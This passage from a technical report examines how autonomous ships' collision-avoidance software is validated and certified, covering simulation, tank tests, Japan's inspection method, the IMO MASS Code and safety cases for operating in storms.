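| Waves average 0.5 m | They average 0.6 m | 10 times higher |
| The ship fails only in waves above 6.9 m | Wave clutter on the radar makes it fail above 5 m | 45 times higher |
| Both of the above | Both of the above | 240 times higher |
| The other ship keeps its course | Once in 10,000 encounters it turns into the ship's path and causes a collision | 100 times higher |

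In all four cases the tester would still report one in a million, give or take 10%. More runs would narrow that margin but would not correct the estimate.

A few calm years of records could change the average wave height by 10 centimetres. The tail is even harder to estimate, because a wave buoy on such a route may never have recorded a 7-metre sea, so someone has to choose a curve and extend it beyond the data. Importance sampling at least makes it easy to check how much the estimate depends on these assumptions. The tester can reweight the same 900 runs for an average of 0.6 metres, without running new simulations, and see the estimate rise tenfold.

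Reweighting can't correct for a sensor effect missing from the simulator, because the runs would have gone differently with it. The ferry simulator used by Vatle and colleagues assumes a calm sea with no wind, roll or pitch, which is reasonable for a canal. Its sensor errors shift the estimated positions of other vessels, but they don't make a vessel vanish or merge two vessels into one. Vanished and merged vessels may be the most dangerous sensor errors on the open sea. Patil and colleagues try to fill this gap with a more realistic radar model.

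Simulated ships can behave better or worse than real ones. If they all follow the COLREGs, the software is never tested against a fisherman who is watching his nets instead of keeping a lookout. Ships steered by a learning program may behave worse than any real crew. The right mix of behavior has to come from recorded traffic, but a model built from AIS tracks, the easiest records to collect, would leave out many of the small boats that are hardest to detect.

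Other failures involve things the simulator doesn't represent. Pair trawlers tow a net between them, but a simulator that models only separate hulls treats the gap as open water. The software can steer through that gap in a billion runs without a recorded failure. The real probability of failure is the simulated probability plus the probability of failures the simulator omits. If those omitted failures cause one accident in 100,000 encounters, reducing the simulated probability from one in a million to one in a billion makes little difference to the total.

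World models might suggest test scenes that nobody thought to list. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors would show next, so engineers don't have to program each flooded street by hand. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites promising results from world models on highways, though for driving a car rather than testing one. But recordings of rare conditions are scarce, and a generated storm may look convincing but produce the wrong radar echoes. World models also don't normally provide a trustworthy probability of meeting that storm at sea, so the scenes they generate are better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they would happen.

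### Checking a simulator against tanks and voyages

Nobody can check the final figure directly, because by the rule of three, confirming a collision probability of one in a million would take 3 million real encounters without a collision. Engineers instead check parts of the simulator, such as how far the ship rolls and at what distance the radar detects a boat. This matters outside research because Japan's inspectors also use a simulator.

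A towing tank is a good place to check a ship's motion. At a scale of 1 to 25, a 150-metre ship becomes a 6-metre model, and a 6.9-metre wave becomes about 28 centimetres high. Speeds shrink by the square root of the scale, so 15 knots becomes 3, which keeps the waves and the hull's motion in proportion. The tank can therefore produce seas that no ship on the route has ever met. The tank reproduces friction less accurately, because the water doesn't become less viscous to match the smaller hull, and engineers have to correct for that. Oliver recommends simulating the tank test itself, so that the simulated and measured results are directly comparable.

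Engineers need recordings from sea to study fog, radar clutter or the actions of a confused fisherman, because a test tank can't reproduce them. They give the simulator the wind, waves and rudder orders from a real voyage and compare the simulated roll and track with the measured ones. Oliver suggests also recording data from the other vessels where possible, and points out that a real encounter is very unlikely to happen twice in the same way.

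The comparison also has to allow for errors in both the simulator's prediction and the ship's measurements. If the simulator predicts a roll of 8°, give or take 1°, and the ship's instruments measure 9.5°, give or take 1°, the ranges overlap and the model may be good enough. If the instruments measure 12° with the same margin, the ranges don't overlap and the model isn't good enough. For the simulator as a whole, Oliver says there is "no trusted method for quantifying the uncertainty in simulation models", and guidance from the classification society DNV relies largely on judging the evidence for each part of the simulator.

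In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, DNV researcher Glomsrud (2024) uses simulation to check whether the parts of a ferry's system meet written contracts, but argues that assurance also requires formal evidence. A contract typically states what a part must achieve as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. If the planner's contract assumes that the radar finds small boats at 2 miles, engineers know to test that assumption at sea.

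A model that matches measurements in moderate weather can still be wrong in severe weather. Suppose one model predicts 2° of roll per metre of wave height, and another adds 0.02° times the cube of the height in metres. In 3-metre waves they differ by about half a degree, which measurement errors could easily hide. In 7-metre waves they predict 14° and about 21°. A year of voyages in waves of up to 3 metres might not show which model is right, though a tank test could.

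The best way to improve sensor models is to record more sensor data in bad weather. A crewed ship can record its radar, cameras and motion through a storm while the captain steers, so engineers can check the models in conditions where they would never let the software take over. These recordings won't reveal a boat that every sensor missed. To measure those misses, engineers have to send out a small boat with a satellite tracker, which should be uncrewed in the worst seas.

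## How inspectors decide what an autonomous ship may do

Inspectors have to approve or refuse a ship long before anyone has enough voyages, or a simulator validated well enough, to know how often the ship will fail in a storm. Japan's transport ministry set out a method for making this decision in June 2025. Speakers at a seminar a year later explained how it had worked on the country's first four autonomous ships.

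### Four steps to a certificate

Midorikawa (2026) explains in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that inspectors first examine the design, using documents, simulations and a risk assessment. They then test the equipment before installation, check it again aboard the ship and finally survey the whole system at sea.

A ship that passes the first three steps gets a certificate as an "initial" autonomous ship, which means people must still take part in every task the system performs. It gets its full certificate only after the survey at sea. MLIT requires the crew to remain in charge of all those tasks during the survey, so a fault shouldn't leave the ship without a navigator.

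ClassNK carries out its own inspections. According to The Nippon Foundation, it certified the four ships before the ministry did.

### Testing the planner

The most detailed part of the method is a test of the planner, which Kokubun (2026) describes in *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)*. Engineers connect each company's planner to a fast simulator, which calculates the ship's track and 13 measures of the result. The planner must pass four sets of scenarios.

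| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Basic | 84 encounters: 13 with one other ship, 4 with one other ship and a change of direction, and 67 with two other ships |
| Practical | Four situations for every planner: the other ship gives way, the other ship moves unexpectedly, a sensor fault or outside force takes the ship off its plan, or no avoidance route exists. Up to seven more to suit the route, such as shallows, fishing boats and shipping lanes |
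| Real-sea | Several encounters in a row, based on recorded traffic in the waters where the ship will sail |
| Accident | Situations from past accidents |

Most of the basic encounters involve two other ships, which makes sense because a turn that avoids one can cause trouble with the next. A planner fails if it tries to pass between two approaching ships, or if it avoids the first by using up the room it needs to avoid the second. It also fails if it clears the first ship and then turns back towards its original course, into the path of the second. Kokubun's other example of failure is crossing directly behind a fishing boat that may be trawling, since its net could be there.

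Some of the 13 measures are distances, such as how far the ship passes ahead of another ship's bow. Another is how quickly the other ship's bearing changes, because a bearing that stays the same while the distance shrinks means the ships are on a collision course. Others estimate how dangerous the situation would seem to a mariner, or how much other vessels restrict the ship's possible courses.

The method sets no pass marks for these measures. A panel of experts watches animations of the results and fails any planner that breaks the rules or makes unacceptably dangerous manoeuvres. If they are unsure, they replay the encounter in a simulator that shows the view from the bridge. In the Japanese version of the slides, 國分 (Kokubun) adds that they also watch the ship as seen from the other vessel.

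Panel members need experience of handling similar ships in the waters concerned and a suitable background, for example as a pilot, a marine accident judge or a teacher of seafarers. They can't work for the company under inspection, but they aren't entirely separate from the programme, because the Japan Ship Technology Research Association organises the panel and the Nippon Foundation pays for both the association's safety project and the development of the ships. The government's inspectors or ClassNK make the final decision.

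All eight planners on the four ships had passed by March 2026. Kokubun doesn't report whether any of them failed at first and had to be changed. The planners may have passed because they are good, but developers also know the 84 basic scenarios in advance and can prepare for them. The result also can't be turned into a failure rate, because the ministry chose the scenarios to cover the collision rules, and ships don't meet them at sea in those proportions.

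Imazu, the chair, wants three versions of each basic scenario, including one in which the other ship behaves unexpectedly and leaves the autonomous ship little room to manoeuvre. That would raise the total from 84 to 252. The extra versions would be especially relevant to storms, because high waves can rule out many turns before another vessel appears.

The panel can judge only as many scenarios as its experts have time for. Kokubun expects software to take over the simplest judgements soon, using a growing collection of past expert decisions. Developers would welcome this because they don't want experts to disagree about the same result. But the software would probably be least reliable for an encounter unlike any the experts had judged.

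### How inspectors check sensors and weather limits

The fast simulator assumes that sensor data are complete and accurate, so a pass shows only how the planner responds to boats in its data. The planner could still steer into a boat that the radar lost among the waves, and running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reveal this problem. One of the practical scenarios includes a sensor fault but begins after the system has detected that the ship is off its plan.

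MLIT also requires the system to monitor vessels, floating objects, weather, visibility and sea conditions, and to combine several sensors. Inspectors confirm this in simulation or with real equipment. They also check that the system can detect when it has left its ODD, and that the crew can override it. Before installation, they check how each device performs and how it responds to faults. According to Yamada's *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (2026), ClassNK follows a similar sequence, and its surveyors attend tests in the factory, aboard the ship and at sea.

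The company must state limits for weather and sea conditions, and the ship must sound an alarm when it exceeds them or is about to. The risk assessment must consider rain, strong wind, dense fog and waves, the possibility that the system doesn't detect a degraded sensor, and foreseeable events that weaken several systems at once.

The most exact weather tests are for berthing. The simulated ship has to follow its track in varying winds and currents, with wave-like errors in its measured position and heading. In berthing, it must stay within half its own length of the track (75 metres for the hypothetical 150-metre cargo ship) and within 10° of the planned heading. Its bow and stern should normally approach the quay at no more than 10 centimetres per second. Testers must also set a separate limit in advance for the error in its final position.

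A gap remains, though it is narrower than the simulator's assumption suggests. The ministry's method tests sensing against a specification that the company writes. The method sets no minimum distance at which the combined sensors must detect a small boat in fog or high waves, and it doesn't require rough weather during the survey at sea. The radar must meet separate IMO standards, but software can still merge two of its echoes into one boat. Inspectors may well ask for more than the written method requires, but outsiders can't tell because Midorikawa and Yamada give no detection results for the four ships.

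The planner's scores also leave out waves. MLIT requires that an avoidance route not create other unacceptable risks, which ought to rule out a turn that makes the ship roll violently, but roll angle is not among the 13 measures.

Testers could narrow the gap with little extra work by running the 84 basic scenarios again with worse data. They could hide a boat until it is a mile away, merge two boats into one or add false contacts. Twenty such changes to each scenario would give 1,680 runs, far too many for a panel to watch, but a computer could rank them by how close the ships came and send the panel only the closest.

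### What a class notation covers

ClassNK approved the container ship Genbu with the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that no vessel on medium- to long-distance coastal routes had received an autonomous navigation notation before. "Nav" stands for navigation, and the number is the level of autonomy. At level 1 people make the decisions, at level 2 the system works while people monitor it, and at level 3 the system basically doesn't need them to intervene.

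The word in brackets gives the phases of a voyage in which the system works, such as berthing or the open sea. The Japanese version of the slides, 山田's *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*, includes "All" as an option. "All" refers only to the phases of a voyage, and the notation doesn't cover weather.

Genbu's backers also call the ship "Level 4 equivalent". Both labels can be correct, but a reader who sees only "Level 4" might not expect a crew to watch the system from berth to berth.

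### Scoring the risks

Itoh (2026), in *Methods and Concepts for Risk Assessment of Autonomous Ships*, describes how assessors score each hazard by adding a severity index to a frequency index. In Itoh's example, each additional point on the frequency index means a tenfold increase in frequency, so adding the indices works like multiplying severity by frequency.

The example is a mistake during an emergency switch to manual control near a quay. The assessors score its severity as 2 and its frequency as 6, because they expect it once per ship-year. The total of 8 is too high, so they recommend a method for training crews and lower the expected frequency to once in ten ship-years. The new total is 7, at which the company should still consider reducing the risk further.

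A tenfold improvement is a lot to expect from training, and Itoh warns against overestimating the effect of such measures. Itoh also advises assessors to estimate frequencies for particular circumstances, which would help them notice a high rate in storms that might be lost in an average with calm hours.

The European Maritime Safety Agency has its own risk tool, RBAT, which a 2025 draft of the MASS Code lists among the methods that assessors may use. With RBAT, assessors go through the automated functions one by one and judge whether each has enough independent safeguards to keep a failure from causing an accident. They don't have to invent a failure rate for new software, but they still have to decide whether two safeguards would fail independently in a storm.

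Many storm hazards arise without any equipment fault. A radar can work as designed and still miss a wooden boat among the waves. The car industry's standard for such hazards is ISO 21448. Engineers using it sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. The same approach would suit ships, although a team that had never heard of pair trawling could follow every step without identifying the hazard it poses.

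### The MASS Code

Japan's method covers ships under Japanese inspection. The IMO adopted the MASS Code for international shipping in May 2026, and it took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. It applies to large cargo ships that trade internationally, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, so it isn't aimed at coastal vessels like Japan's four. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not aboard.

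The Code is goal-based. A goal-based rule requires the ship to detect other vessels in time to avoid them and leaves the method to the designer, whereas a traditional rule might require a radar that shows a 10-metre boat at 3 nautical miles. MarineLink's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* (2026) lists the draft's chapters, which include risk assessment, software, anchoring, and search and rescue.

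Goals suit a technology that is still changing, but the country where the ship is registered has to turn "in time" into a number of miles, often with help from a classification society. Yamada presents ClassNK's guidelines as the detailed layer beneath the Code's goals.

The 2025 draft, parts of which MLIT reproduces, required designers to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and gave heavy weather in the dark as an example. A ship that left its safe operating limits had to enter a testable fallback state that its designers had defined in advance. That state was not allowed to create an intolerable risk, and some ships would need more than one independent fallback available at any time. The committee papers from May 2026 that Yamada cites also call for a fallback plan, with conditions for each phase of a voyage.

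A large uncrewed cargo ship would struggle to meet this requirement near a coast, where an engine failure in deep water during an onshore gale would rule out all the minimal risk conditions described earlier. The ship would need a second means of propulsion that doesn't share the first one's fuel, or a tug close by. Otherwise the owner should keep it off that route when the forecast is bad.

The draft also required enough dedicated people, including the master, to operate a ship until an emergency was over, so one master couldn't do this for ten ships in the same storm.

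According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, the IMO's safety committee is scheduled to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase" for the voluntary Code. Work on a mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

That leaves little time to gather experience before the drafting starts. If countries report only how many ships sailed without an accident, the IMO will learn very little about storms from the phase. It would be far more useful to report hours broken down by weather, as in the fuller trial log described earlier.

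### A safety case for 4-metre waves

An inspection produces many documents, including operating limits, a list of hazards and test reports. A safety case connects them in one written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Suppose the cargo ship is allowed to steer itself in waves of up to 2.5 metres, and its owner wants to raise the limit to 4 metres. The owner claims that the ship will avoid small boats in those waves without rolling dangerously. For that claim to hold, at least four things must be true.

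| Smaller claim | Hazard if it is false | Evidence before approval | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship can tell when waves exceed 4 m | It carries on outside its ODD | Comparison of its wave estimates with a buoy's | Late or missing alarms |
| Its sensors find a 10-metre boat at 3 nautical miles | It has too little time to turn | Repeated passes by a test boat in rough water | Boats first detected at shorter range |
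| The planner can avoid the boat without a dangerous roll | Collision, shifted cargo or capsize | Tank tests, then simulated encounters with waves | Roll angle in every avoidance turn |
| An officer can take over in time if needed | Nobody avoids the boat | Timed drills in rough weather | Time from alarm to manual control |

Writing the argument out can expose a weakness that separate tests would miss. A boat 3 miles away, closing at 20 knots, reaches the ship in 9 minutes. The slowest captain surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed 10 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, so the fourth claim fails for that captain even if the sensors work perfectly. The owner could fix this by changing the ODD to let the software steer in waves above 2.5 metres only when an officer is already on the bridge.

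To show with 95% confidence that the ship's sensors miss the test boat on at most 5% of passes, they must detect it on 59 passes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. As with hours at sea, passes in a single storm would provide less evidence, so the tests should cover several storms.

Confidence in the overall case also shrinks as the number of claims grows. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims may be only 80% sure that all of them are true, because the four 5% doubts can add up to 20%. The table may also be missing a row, so a reviewer from outside the company should look for omissions as well as check the evidence in the existing rows.

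The last column matters because some problems will appear only in service. ClassNK accepts in *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) that with new technology the problem that "you won't know until you use it" will remain. MLIT requires each ship to record when the system starts and stops, when it asks the crew to take over, when they do so, and the data it uses to judge its limits, such as wind. The ship must also keep radar images and a record of what people said on the bridge. These records are close to the log that the sea trials lacked, though wind is only an example in the requirement and wave height isn't mentioned.

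Masters or owners must also report when the system stops working properly within its limits without calling the crew, or keeps operating outside its limits without detecting it, even if no accident follows. The ministry can publish these reports. This duty should reveal many faults that would otherwise stay within a company, provided that someone aboard notices them. But ships have to keep the recordings for only six months, so an owner who wants to compare one winter's storms with the next will need to keep them longer.

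### Widening the limits in steps

An owner can ask to raise the limit to 4 metres in stages. Japan already has a procedure for this, since MLIT requires a new risk assessment and approval of the revised operating document whenever the ODD changes.

Inspectors could let the software steer in slightly higher waves at each step while an officer watches from the bridge. Suppose ten identical ships sail all year, and the inspectors want to rule out a rate of one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours before they let the officer leave the bridge in those waves. By the rule of three, each step would require a combined 3,000 hours in those waves without a dangerous failure.

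| Wave height | Share of time (invented) | Hours a year for ten ships | Time to reach 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 m | 5% | 4,380 | 8 months |
| 3 to 4 m | 2% | 1,750 | 21 months |
| Above 4 m | 0.5% | 440 | 7 years |

Each step takes longer than the one before, because higher waves are rarer. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3,000 hours to about 4,700. Manual control and major software updates would add further delay.

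The top step will probably need other evidence as well. If tank tests and sensor trials justified 90% prior confidence in a target of one failure per 10,000 hours, the conservative Bayesian method described earlier would cut the requirement to 830 hours. Ten ships could collect those hours in less than two years, which is still a long time but one an owner could plan for.

Raising one limit at a time doesn't account for combinations of conditions, which were also missing from the B ZERO limits. The inspectors could approve 4-metre waves only when visibility is above 5 miles, and allow less visibility after the fleet has spent enough hours in rough, hazy weather. The inspectors and the owner should also agree in advance what would lower a limit again. Otherwise they will have to argue about it just after an incident, when each has a reason to play down or exaggerate what happened.

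### Do autonomous ships face a higher standard?

Developers could fairly object that no captain is tested this way. Officers qualify through exams and time at sea, and nobody runs them through 84 scenarios in front of a panel or measures how often they miss a small boat in fog. If software is already safer than a tired crew in some conditions, demanding years of extra evidence leaves the more dangerous navigator in charge.

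The MASS Code requires autonomous ships to meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Sakurai notes that a ship with a smaller crew must still be as safe as a conventional one in an emergency. ClassNK (2025) applied the same standard when it qualified ARS, a planner made by Japan Marine Science, as equivalent in safety to technology designed under existing rules.

Officers and planners are judged on different evidence, for good reason. An officer's exam also covers only a few situations, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass it behave at sea. For example, an officer who has never seen pair trawling may wonder why two boats are keeping exactly level and call them on the radio. Nobody has comparable experience of how a planner behaves outside its 84 scenarios.

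Software also repeats its mistakes across a fleet. Suppose ten ships each meet the same odd situation once a year. If one captain in ten would mishandle it, the fleet should expect one accident a year. If all ten ships run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that it mishandles the situation, the average is also one accident, but the actual number will be either zero or ten unless the company fixes the software after the first. Software does have the advantage that one update can correct all ten ships, while the other nine captains may never learn from one captain's mistake. Still, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before running the same software on ten ships, even if the required level of safety is the same.

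The objection is stronger when applied to the baseline. "As safe as a conventional ship" means little in a storm if nobody knows how often conventional ships come close to disaster in one. Without that figure, an inspector can accept almost any evidence or keep asking for more, depending on how cautious they are.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by putting experienced officers through the same scenarios in the bridge simulator. The panel could judge the tracks without knowing whether a person or a planner had steered. Some officers would probably fail, and their results would show how demanding the test is. The comparison is more pressing because Kokubun forecasts that in 2040 crewed and autonomous ships will share the seas equally, and crews will be expected to manoeuvre as the software does.
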